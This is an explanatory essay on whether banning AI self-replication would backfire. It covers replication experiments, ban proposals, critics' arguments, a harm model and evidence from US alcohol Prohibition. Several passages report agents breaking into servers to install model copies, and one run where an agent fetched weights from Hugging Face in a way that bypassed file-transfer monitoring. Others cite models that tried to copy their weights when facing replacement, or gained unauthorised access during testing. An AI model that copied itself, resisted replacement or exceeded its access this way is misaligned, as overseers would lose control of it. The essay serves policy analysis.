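# Would a ban on AI systems copying themselves backfire? Prohibition, black markets and the evidence from earlier bans

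## AI systems that copy themselves, and the proposals to forbid it

Autonomous replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on other computers without a person directing the steps. Safety researchers treat it as a danger sign because, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, nobody can easily track down or shut off copies running in places their makers do not know about. Since 2024, scientists, campaigners and members of the US Congress have proposed rules that would prevent autonomous replication, some naming it explicitly and others covering it by implication. A replication ban is a law or treaty that forbids autonomous replication, or forbids building or running systems capable of it.

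Critics expect such a ban to backfire, meaning that total harm would be higher than with no ban. They point to earlier attempts by governments and courts to restrict alcohol, drugs, encryption and file-sharing. Whether the comparison holds depends partly on what a ban would forbid and how much of that AI systems can already do.

### What a copy consists of

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training, the expensive part of making a model, adjusts the weights until the program predicts text well. The weights are then saved in a file, and anyone who has it can copy it like any other file.

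The files vary widely in size. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) describes running one of Google's smallest models, with 1 billion parameters, on a cheap single-board computer in his house. Compressed to four bits a parameter, it filled 768 megabytes. It followed the rules he gave it but then tried to switch on a garage light that does not exist, which suggests that models of that size are not very reliable. Nolan reports estimates of more than 5 trillion parameters for some frontier models. Compressed the same way, such a model would fill about 2.5 terabytes, and it needs a data centre to run.

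The weights file does nothing by itself. To run the model, a machine needs enough memory and processing power, as well as inference software, which loads the weights into memory and does the arithmetic that turns a prompt into a reply. An AI agent, a model that acts on a computer as well as answering questions, also needs instructions and a harness, the software that passes the model's output to the computer as commands and feeds back the results. Copying an agent means getting the weights, software and instructions onto a new machine that can run them, and starting the agent there. The copy lasts only as long as the machine stays on and nobody removes it.

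Who can copy a model depends on who has its weights. Google, the Chinese companies Alibaba and Z.ai, and many others publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, copy and run. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access over the internet, so a customer's agent that runs on Claude or GPT has no weights file to copy.

Installing an open-weight model is routine for a person with some technical skill. In autonomous replication, the AI system does the whole job itself, from finding a machine to starting the copy. If the copy can do the same, the number of copies can keep growing after the original is switched off.

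### Whose approval

Most copying of AI systems is routine. A company starts another thousand instances of its model to meet customer demand, or a student downloads an open-weight model onto a laptop. These are examples of owner copying, which is not autonomous replication because a person or firm decides to make the copy and carries it out.

In authorised copying, an owner gives an agent a large job and lets it start more copies of itself on rented servers. This counts as autonomous replication because no person directs the steps, but the owner has agreed to it and can be held responsible for the result.

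Most of the worry is about unapproved copying, in which a system copies itself without the agreement of anyone responsible for it. It might do this to avoid being replaced, or merely because a second copy would help with a task it already has.

Approval here means approval by whoever is responsible for the AI system, not by the owner of the computer that receives the copy. A criminal who releases an AI-driven worm (a program that spreads itself from one computer to the next) has approved every copy it makes, even though the owners of the infected computers have not consented. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two threats: people who deploy self-copying agents on purpose, and agents that replicate on their own initiative. A rule that addresses one threat may have no effect on the other.

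### How far the capability has come

In the first widely noticed demonstration, in December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai instructed agents built on two open-weight models to replicate, and gave them access to the computers they would need. The agent running on Meta's Llama 3.1 produced a separate, live copy in 50% of trials, and the one running on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 did so in 90%. According to Air and colleagues, the same group later reached 70% with a smaller Qwen model of 32 billion parameters, again with direct access to the target machine. The trials showed that a model could install a copy of itself, but not whether it could gain access to a machine it had not been given.

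In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute introduced RepliBench, which divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a developer's systems, installing them on new hardware, and persisting there for long periods. It tests these abilities with 86 tasks in 20 families. On 15 of the 20 families, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The institute concluded that none of the five models it tested posed a credible threat of self-replication at that time, but that they were improving rapidly. The tasks were separate, and nobody had yet combined them into a single run.

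Both results are now out of date. In May 2026 Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published an experiment that combined the two earlier tests. Each run placed an agent on one computer and a deliberately insecure web server on another, connected by an isolated network. The researchers gave the agent a single prompt to break into the server and install a complete copy of a model with its harness, and no one intervened after that. They counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered requests. Some models refused to take part, so the table lists refusals separately.

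| Model | Weights copied | Refusals | Working copies in the remaining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 42 of 127 | 0 of 85 |
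| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | its own | 1 of 26 | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | its own | 0 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT models could not access their own weights, so they copied an open-weight Qwen model instead. Their scores therefore measure skill at breaking in and installing a model, and Air and colleagues offer them as an estimate of how well open-weight models will do once they catch up. The samples are small, but the improvement is clear. Claude's score rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, and an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters did better than an earlier one with 122 billion.

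The copies could also copy themselves. In staged tests with the 122-billion-parameter model, a copy succeeded against a second machine in 9% of runs, and a copy of that copy succeeded against a third in 6%. The researchers also ran one chain on rented servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first server, and it installed itself on the other three in succession within 2 hours and 41 minutes, when they stopped it. A chain like this spreads only if each copy makes, on average, more than one successor. At a success rate of 9%, a copy would need about eleven attempts on suitable targets to make one.

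Suitable targets were plentiful in the experiment because the researchers had built them, giving each server a single easy flaw and no layers of defence. One unplanned observation may matter more for a ban than the success rates do. In a minority of successful runs, the agent worked out that the same model was available on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing AI models, and downloaded it from there instead of transferring the weights from the first machine. Nothing in the prompt suggested this. An authority that watched for large files leaving infected machines would have missed those copies.

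All of this ran on data-centre processors, which are expensive and usually have an owner who monitors spending. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), of the Frontier Red Team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested whether much less powerful hardware would be enough. In one test they had a model with 9 billion parameters set up a language model on unfamiliar devices, and it succeeded on 8 of 9 hardware types. In another they split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. No single box had enough memory to hold the model, but together they ran it at 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a reply of 500 tokens (words or parts of words) would take more than twenty minutes.

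The widely reported test used eight cloud computers posing as Android devices on a firewalled network. An agent had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and get a language model working on each. Of the open-weight models that Zhou and Freeman tried, only GLM-5.2, a large model from Z.ai, completed the cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. In the fifth it reached seven, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Smaller models managed individual steps but had trouble combining them. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

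Zhou and Freeman forecast that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026, based on how quickly small models have improved. They expect a replicator built on such a model to spread slowly, taking days to double, and to be hard to stop because it would have no central point to switch off. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days, one would become two million in about nine weeks, assuming there were enough vulnerable devices and nobody intervened.

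A network of two million devices is realistic. 华尔街见闻 cites Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, mostly TV boxes and cheap routers, that passed that number at its peak. At 15 boxes per copy, a network that size could run about 133,000 copies of the model. The article puts their combined output at 80,000 tokens a second, equivalent to about 40 high-end Nvidia processors, though the measured speed gives closer to 52,000 tokens a second. Either way, a very large outbreak would have the computing power of one or two data-centre racks, and it would be dangerous much more for its persistence than for its intelligence.

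The test conditions were easier than real ones in several ways. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists limits that Zhou and Freeman themselves state: the simulated devices required no login, so the result is an upper bound; the model directing the operation ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it; and the year-end date is a rough estimate.

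Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected more bluntly that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs were instructed to spread, and that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, an AI researcher, and Brandon Vigliarolo of *The Register* made similar complaints, but Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School took the post as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

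Kurtzer has a point about the word "self". GLM-5.2 stayed on its server throughout, and the model it installed on the devices was much smaller and could not have continued alone. The experiment showed a large model installing small ones, and the household replicator is an extrapolation from that. The objection is weaker against the Palisade experiment, in which the Qwen models moved their own weights and the copies continued, though on far better hardware and also under orders.

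Air and colleagues mention two earlier findings on whether AI systems would copy themselves without orders, as distinct from whether they can. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate when they controlled a cluster of servers and came under operational pressure. Meinke and colleagues found in 2024 that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced. Both findings came from staged situations. In July 2026, Common Dreams reported, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during internal testing. Breaking in is only one part of replication, however. Zhou and Freeman, quoted by Saxton, wrote in October, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

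As of December 2026, agents can carry out every step of copying themselves onto weakly defended machines when someone tells them to. Successful, sustained copying without approval is still a forecast. Anthropic advises hardening systems against replicators and also preparing for "a world where they are here to stay", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

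### The texts

The Asilomar AI Principles, which thousands of researchers and industry figures have endorsed since 2017, call for strict safety and control measures on AI systems designed to replicate themselves in ways that could quickly increase their number, but not for a ban. Scientists proposed a prohibition in March 2024, at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of conferences between Chinese and Western scientists. In the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the participants, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, declared that no AI "should be able to copy or improve itself" without "explicit human approval and assistance".

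This rule requires consent and falls well short of a total ban. Owners could still legally copy their systems, and at least some authorised copying by the systems themselves would also be legal. The words "and assistance" suggest that a person must take part as well as agree. If so, an agent that has its owner's permission but does all the work alone would still break the rule. The signatories did not say how much help is enough.

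The phrase "should be able to", by contrast, broadens the rule to cover systems that could copy themselves, whether or not they ever do. Qwen3.6-27B can copy itself when told to, and anyone can download it. Whether it already breaks the rule depends on whose approval counts. If any person's instruction is enough, a criminal's AI worm complies with the rule on replication, which the scientists in Beijing can hardly have intended. If only the responsible owner's approval counts, somebody has to decide who is responsible for a file that is on many thousands of computers.

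The statement also defines copying, which covers exact copies and new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities". That definition would seem to exclude Claude Opus 4.6 installing a weaker Qwen model and GLM-5.2 putting a small model on a TV box. The break-in itself might violate the statement's separate red line against autonomous cyberattacks, but only if it caused serious financial loss or equivalent harm. The signatories wanted governments to enforce the red lines by registering the most capable models and training runs and by opening their markets only to countries that met a common standard. Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross the lines.

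The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures launched in September 2025 to coincide with the United Nations General Assembly, asked governments to agree on international limits for AI by the end of 2026. It leaves the exact limits to negotiation, but one of its examples is a ban on developing or deploying systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. This wording drops the earlier requirement of human assistance, so it would plainly allow authorised copying. It would still ban systems that are able to copy themselves without authorisation, whether or not they do so.

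In September 2026, two American legislators, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, took a less direct approach by proposing to outlaw superintelligence altogether. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would forbid anyone to develop or deploy a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

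The sponsors' summary does not mention replication. The proposal might still cover it indirectly, since the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities "like subverting shutdown commands", and a system with copies beyond its operator's reach has more or less done that. But the agency would monitor frontier systems, while much of the evidence on self-copying concerns small ones. No one would call a model with 27 billion parameters superintelligent, even if it spreads from server to server.

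The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published the newest proposal, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, on 4 December 2026 as a model for legislators to take up. The act would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys certain AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous outright. In introducing it, the institute lists cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and the evasion of human control as the dangers, but does not mention copying. A self-replicating system could plausibly fall under evasion of human control, depending on how a legislature defined that category.

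While these proposals accumulated, the companies loosened their voluntary rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public commitment on when a model needs stricter safeguards, originally included autonomous replication as a trigger. According to Air and colleagues, the 2024 version made it a checkpoint that did not by itself require those safeguards, and the 2026 version removed it from the thresholds for them entirely. OpenAI moved autonomous replication from the capabilities it tracks to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

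## The argument that a ban would backfire, step by step

People who oppose AI bans usually give several reasons at once, such as lost medical research, lost freedom and competition with China. The claim that a replication ban would backfire is narrower. It is a claim about cause and effect, and it has six steps:

1. People, and perhaps AI systems themselves, still have reasons to make copies after the ban.
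2. The ban removes the legal ways of doing so.
3. Some of the copying moves to another country or supplier, or takes a different technical form. This is displacement.
4. Enforcement removes the most visible copies first, so those that hide well make up a growing share of the rest. This is selection for concealment.
5. Law-abiding operators stop, leaving the less scrupulous ones. This is adverse selection of suppliers.
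6. The copying that remains is more dangerous and harder to see.

To show that a ban would fail to end copying, a critic only has to show displacement, meaning that demand would persist and the copying would have somewhere else to go. Many supporters of bans would grant both points. To show that governments would also lose track of the remaining copies, the critic has to show that enforcement would catch the visible ones first. But a ban could leave a black market that nobody can measure and still prevent most of the harm. It would backfire only if the remaining copies did more harm than all the copying it prevented would have done.

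How much of the argument applies depends on the ban's wording. A law that forbade only unapproved copying would have little legal supply to remove and few law-abiding operators to drive out. A law that also covered systems merely able to copy themselves, as the scientists' red lines do, could reach open-weight models that people already use for ordinary work. The steps about lost supply and departing operators would then be much more plausible.

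### Who makes the argument

The fullest version of the argument comes from a 2023 online debate about whether governments should pause development of the most powerful AI. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose predicted that a pause in Western countries would push research underground and towards countries with looser rules. Illegal labs would appear inside the pausing countries, use hardware abroad to avoid detection, and "presumably put much less emphasis on safety than legal ones". The researchers who cared least about safety would join foreign labs, perhaps remotely. Legal labs would exploit gaps in the definition of a banned model, and enforcement would get harder as hardware became smaller and cheaper.

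Belrose admitted that some of her predictions were probably wrong. She also objected that a pause would leave safety researchers with only weaker models to study, and that progress might come in a dangerous jump when the pause ended. Neither objection depends on a black market. The first could also apply to a ban on copying. If the ban covered every system capable of replication, researchers would need an exemption to run experiments like Palisade's.

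Scott Alexander put the adverse selection argument most simply in *Pause For Thought* (2023), his summary of the debate for his blog Astral Codex Ten. The companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so it hurts them for no gain unless governments are very good at enforcing it on everyone else.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, came closer to the subject of copying in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which argued against licensing the development of powerful models. He thought licensing would leave most people with access only through restricted services such as ChatGPT. Anyone who obtained a model through theft, bribery or blackmail, he wrote, could pass it on for nothing, and organisations with about $100 million to spend could train their own. He concluded that full access would end up with groups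 that had either massive resources or "the moral disregard to steal them".

Howard proposed regulating what people do with AI and leaving model development unregulated. A law against letting an agent copy itself without approval would regulate a use. His essay is therefore a serious objection to banning systems that can replicate, but a much weaker objection to banning the act of replication.

Other critics focus on displacement abroad. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, called bans and pauses "largely futile" in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) because many nations will not agree to them. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), argued similarly against the Sanders and Casar bill in ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026).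 He said that China would not stop developing advanced AI just because the United States did, and that letting it pull ahead would do "nothing to eliminate the underlying risks".

If Chinese labs would have done the same work anyway, an American ban would be futile but would not backfire, because the danger would stay the same. Castro argues that the ban would make things worse because China would also gain a decisive lead, damaging American security and competitiveness. That argument is hard to apply to copying, since it is unclear what lead a country would gain by letting agents copy themselves without anyone's approval.

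*The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an essay in the online magazine Mindplex, makes the argument most bluntly. It adapts a slogan against gun control: "if ASI [artificial superintelligence] is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it". It says criminals and terrorists might build black-market versions from leaked code. Its author also believes that creating superintelligence is humanity's "cosmic destiny and duty", and so would presumably oppose even a ban that worked.

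Commenters on forums about AI risk sometimes compare restrictions on AI with drug prohibition. One lists cocaine, heroin, Olympic doping and luxury goods in North Korea as things that global bans have failed to stop. Another suggests that limits on computing hardware would speed up the search for more efficient software, much as drug prohibition produced stronger cannabis. The cannabis comparison is more useful to a critic of a ban because it gives a reason why the banned thing might get worse, while the list is evidence only that banned things persist.

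In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the familiar points that malicious actors can ignore licensing rules and that enforcement would require "increasingly draconian measures" as AI gets cheaper. But they worry more that restrictions could make society brittle. A society that relies on keeping AI in a few hands may neglect the defences it would need if the restrictions failed. It would also depend on a small number of models, so a flaw in one could affect many applications at once, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

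*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) argues that controls on nuclear weapons are at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, it argues, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. If governments rely on restriction, the damage will therefore be greater "when the dam eventually breaks". This outcome doesn't require a black market, but it does require governments to neglect other defences because they have a ban. Such neglect is plausible but avoidable, since a government could forbid autonomous replication and still pay to secure the machines that a replicator would infect.

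Two forum posts deal more directly with copies that nobody can withdraw. *The Inevitable Emergence of Black Market LLM Infrastructure* (2025) argues that once a developer releases a capable open-weight language model, later regulation cannot revoke it. The post predicts that sellers will offer versions without safety guardrails, tuned for jobs such as cyberattacks, but concedes that regulation can make models harder to get.

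The other, *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication*, describes selection for concealment among the AI systems themselves. The copies that survive attempts to remove them will be those that protect themselves, for instance by playing dead. But the post is a warning about self-copying AI. The selection it describes would begin as soon as anyone started cleaning infected machines, with or without a ban. A critic who uses the post to argue against a ban has to explain why a ban would strengthen that selection.

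Most of these writers were discussing limits on AI development, so applying their argument to copying is mostly an extension of what they said. The argument is stronger for copying in one respect, because copying a model takes far less money, hardware and skill than training one and so should be easier to move or hide. But demand is probably weaker. Companies spend billions of dollars developing AI, but few have any reason to want a system that copies itself without approval. The remaining demand would come from criminals, careless operators and possibly the systems themselves.

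### What supporters of bans reply

Supporters concede much of this. *Why a research ban?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for outlawing research into more efficient AI algorithms. It accepts that some people might start "an underground network for sharing research results", but estimates that a ban would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations, and argues that police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest. Underground researchers would also have less funding than researchers have today.

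The 99.9% figure is a guess. It also counts people, which makes sense for research because people are needed to do it. The figure is less reassuring for software that can spread without people, because one determined operator could start an outbreak.

In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that if people could train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, controls would have to be more onerous and would fail sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should stop the research that would make such training possible, while Narayanan and Kapoor would spend the effort on defences. Much of this disagreement is about what AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that for someone who expects superintelligence, restricting AI to a few actors seems appealing and possibly necessary.

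In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* (2026), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI accept that a proposed American ban on new data centres would lead companies to build in places such as the United Arab Emirates or China, or to put the money into better algorithms. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model equivalent to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has fallen from about $43,000 to $73. Their solution is an international prohibition on superintelligence that takes effect only once enough countries have joined, backed by mutual inspection and sanctions.

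Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, would begin with a ban in Britain and then build a coalition. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), he argues that superintelligent AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons because a bomb cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down.

A treaty would reduce displacement only if countries could check on one another. Aaron Scher presented a draft treaty in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) and acknowledges that verification is difficult, particularly when inspectors have to tell benign AI from dangerous AI. A ban on copying would add to the difficulty, because an approved copy and an unapproved one can be identical files running on identical software.

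Belrose opposes even a global pause because she thinks the institutions needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. David Manheim, another participant in the 2023 debate, replied that most treaties do some good even when they fall short of their aims, and that none has led to global tyranny. He cited arms limits and the bans on human cloning and ozone-destroying chemicals. Supporters of a ban can also question their opponents' precedents. American campaigns against strong encryption in the 1990s and Bitcoin around 2021 never produced an outright ban, as an Atlantic Council commentary (2026) notes.

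### How much worse the remaining copies would have to be

Both sides agree that a ban would leave fewer lawful copies and some unlawful ones. To judge whether it backfires, one has to compare totals:

total harm = number of copies × average harm per copy

Suppose that without a ban there would be 1,000 copies, each doing one unit of harm on average, and that a ban cuts the number to 200. If the average harm per copy rises fourfold, the total is 800 units, a fifth lower than without the ban. If it rises sixfold, the total is 1,200, a fifth higher. A fivefold rise would leave total harm unchanged, because the ban leaves one copy in five.

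The more copying a ban prevents, the more harmful the remaining copies must be for the ban to backfire. If the ban halves the number of copies, it backfires only if the average harm per copy more than doubles. If it prevents 90% of copies, average harm has to rise more than tenfold, and if it prevents 99.9%, more than a thousandfold.

Average harm can rise without any copy becoming more dangerous. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 copies are harmless and the other 200 do five units of harm each, so the total is again 1,000 units. If the ban drives out all 800 harmless copies and misses every harmful one, average harm rises fivefold, but the total stays the same.

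Removing copies that do some harm or none cannot increase the total harm, however badly the authorities choose their targets. Selection for concealment and the loss of law-abiding operators can therefore make a ban useless, but they cannot by themselves make it backfire. A ban backfires only if the remaining copies do more harm than they would have done without it, or if it brings new harmful copies into existence.

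A ban might push operators to software that is harder to find and remove, which would give each copy longer to do damage. Criminals might take over the customers that lawful firms stopped serving. Some of the lawful copies might also have been doing protective work, such as looking for security flaws, and without them the harmful copies would have easier targets. Howard similarly argues that wide access to open models lets more people help find and counter threats.

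The number of copies of software that spreads is also less stable than the number of bottles of whisky. If the 200 remaining copies doubled every three days, there would be 1,000 again within a week. A single round of removals would achieve little unless the ban also slowed the spread, so the count has to cover the whole period, not just the day after a raid.

A single catastrophic copy could outweigh all the ordinary harm. Suppose each copy, besides its one unit of ordinary harm, has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster that does a million units of harm. That adds one unit of expected harm per copy, so the total expected harm without a ban becomes 2,000 units. The table compares this total with two possible results of the same ban.

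| Case | Copies | Ordinary harm | Expected harm from disasters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Ban: six times the ordinary harm per copy, same chance of disaster | 200 | 1,200 | 200 | 1,400 |
| Ban: same ordinary harm per copy, ten times the chance of disaster | 200 | 200 | 2,000 | 2,200 |

In the first of these results, the black market is worse than the legal one in every ordinary way, but the ban is still worth having because there are fewer chances of disaster. In the second, ordinary harm falls by 80% but the ban backfires, perhaps because nobody notices the hidden copies until it is too late. Nobody knows the chance of disaster per copy, or how much concealment would raise it. Records of drinking and overdoses under earlier bans can help estimate ordinary harm, but they contain very little about disasters of this kind.

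## Whether alcohol Prohibition reduced drinking in the United States

Federal law banned the alcohol trade in the United States from January 1920 to December 1933, a policy and period known as Prohibition. It is the standard example of a ban that created a black market. Nobody disputes that the black market existed, but it is much less clear how far total drinking fell despite it, and how much of the fall the ban caused.

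### What the law forbade

The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibited the manufacture, sale, transport, import and export of intoxicating liquor, but did not define the term. Congress defined it in the Volstead Act, setting the threshold at 0.5% alcohol, which covered practically every alcoholic drink. This was stricter than many people had expected. According to the historian Jack Blocker's *Did Prohibition Really Work?* (2006), brewers had assumed that beer of moderate strength would stay legal, and many voters had backed state laws that closed saloons but still let people drink at home.

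Drinking remained legal, and people could keep liquor at home for themselves and their guests. The law also allowed sacramental wine, medicinal liquor and industrial alcohol. Brewers could make near beer by brewing ordinary beer and removing most of the alcohol, and grape growers could sell a concentrate that customers turned into wine. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, point out that some medicinal liquor, near beer and industrial alcohol ended up in the illegal trade. Smugglers brought in more, and home and small-scale production may have been the most important source.

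Federal and state governments shared responsibility for enforcement. The Anti-Saloon League, the main lobby for Prohibition, expected state police and courts to do most of the work and did not insist on an adequate federal force. Blocker writes that this arrangement let the states do very little in practice.

Prohibition wiped out most of the legal alcohol industry. The United States had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none ten years later. The number of distilleries fell by 85% and the number of legal retailers by 90%. These figures don't measure how much people drank, because small illegal producers took over part of the market.

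### Estimating what nobody recorded

Taxed sales give a fair idea of how much Americans drank before and after Prohibition. Bootleggers paid no tax, so researchers have to estimate drinking during Prohibition from proxies, which are measures that rise and fall with drinking. The economist Clark Warburton made the classic attempt in his 1932 book *The Economic Results of Prohibition*. He used records such as drunkenness arrests, deaths from alcoholism and admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis. The national arrest figures he examined suggested that Prohibition had only a modest effect.

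Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), estimated consumption from mortality, mental health and crime statistics. They found that it fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level when the ban began, then rose over the next several years to 60–70% of that level. Consumption was about the same just after repeal as in the last years of the ban.

Sales figures from after repeal are lower still. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2020), in *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, report that alcohol sales per person were 37% of their 1910 peak in 1934, the first year of legal trade, and still only 58% in 1939. Sales did not pass the peak until the 1970s. The 1934 figure probably understates drinking, since legal producers were just restarting and some customers must still have been buying from bootleggers. The Depression also left people with less to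 spend, and cigarette consumption fell by about 15% between 1929 and 1933 without any ban.

The size of the fall in drinking also depends on the starting point. Blocker reports that consumption rose by nearly a third between 1900 and 1913, to 2.6 gallons of pure alcohol a year per person of drinking age. Comparing Prohibition with those years makes the fall look larger, because drinking was unusually high then.

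### How much of the fall the ban caused

The best-known evidence that Prohibition reduced drinking is the death rate from cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver that heavy drinking causes. It averaged 7.3 per 100,000 people during Prohibition and 11.5 in the other years from 1900 to 1997. Several authors have compared a year such as 1915 with one such as 1925 and credited the ban with a fall of almost 50%.

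Dills and Miron found a serious problem with this comparison. Cirrhosis deaths began to decline slowly in 1908, fell faster from about 1916, and had almost reached their low point by 1919, before the amendment took effect. Deaths also did not jump after repeal, but this is weaker evidence because cirrhosis can take years to develop.

State bans probably do not explain the early decline. Although 31 states had adopted one by 1918, most of these states were rural, and 52% of Americans still lived in states without a ban. Many of the laws were also weak. Alabama, for instance, let each citizen import two quarts of spirits every fifteen days. Cirrhosis fell most steeply in states that had no ban before 1920, including New York and Pennsylvania.

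Wartime measures are a more plausible cause. Congress closed the distilleries in 1917 and the breweries in 1918, and banned the sale of liquor for drinking from July 1919. If these measures count as part of Prohibition, a comparison that starts in January 1920 leaves out some of its effect. Dills and Miron doubt that the measures explain much, because people could still drink existing stocks and Congress voted no money for enforcement. They suggest other possible causes, such as the collapse in immigration and the deaths of many potential cirrhosis patients in the war and the 1918 influenza epidemic.

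They analysed death rates state by state to isolate the effect of the national ban, adjusting for state bans, the years 1917–1919, liquor taxes, income, age and sex. They also used the British cirrhosis rate to allow for changing attitudes to drink, since the temperance movement was international. They then estimated what would have happened without Prohibition. Depending on the adjustments, the ban's estimated effect ranged from a 21% increase in cirrhosis deaths to a 31% reduction, and averaged a 12.6% reduction. They concluded that the ban reduced cirrhosis by about 10–20%.

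Dills and Miron also estimate that a 1% change in drinking changes cirrhosis deaths by only 0.4–0.7%. On those figures, a 10–20% fall in cirrhosis would correspond to a 14–50% fall in drinking, which is closer to Miron and Zwiebel's estimates.

Arrests for drunkenness respond to changes in drinking much faster than liver disease does. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Dills, Jacobson and Miron, 2005) used two surveys of police departments, one by a group that supported Prohibition and the other by a group that opposed it. The larger survey covered up to 599 cities. Before 1920, arrests in both surveys had tracked alcohol consumption closely. Arrests fell every year from 1913 to 1920, rose again from 1921, and levelled off in 1923 at 36–52% below their average before 1918.

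Dills and colleagues adjusted for state and wartime bans, taxes, income and the share of young people in the population. They concluded that Prohibition cut arrests by roughly 20–30% in 1920–1922 and had almost no effect in 1923–1925, so they attribute all of the later gap to other factors.

That estimate of zero is uncertain. National income, federal taxes and the federal ban were the same for every city in a given year, so despite its thousands of observations, the study has only 12 to 14 years with which to separate their effects. One of the surveys ended in 1923, so its evidence on later Prohibition comes from a single year. Police may also have changed how they treated drunks. The figures would understate the ban's effect if police made more arrests for the same amount of drinking, and overstate it if they made fewer.

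Boston University's *The 100th Anniversary of Prohibition Reminds Us That Bans Rarely Work* notes that the first two years of the ban coincided with a severe recession, and that drinking recovered as people could again afford illegal liquor. Some of the initial fall may therefore have been due to the recession rather than the law, and some of the rebound to rising incomes rather than the growing skill of bootleggers.

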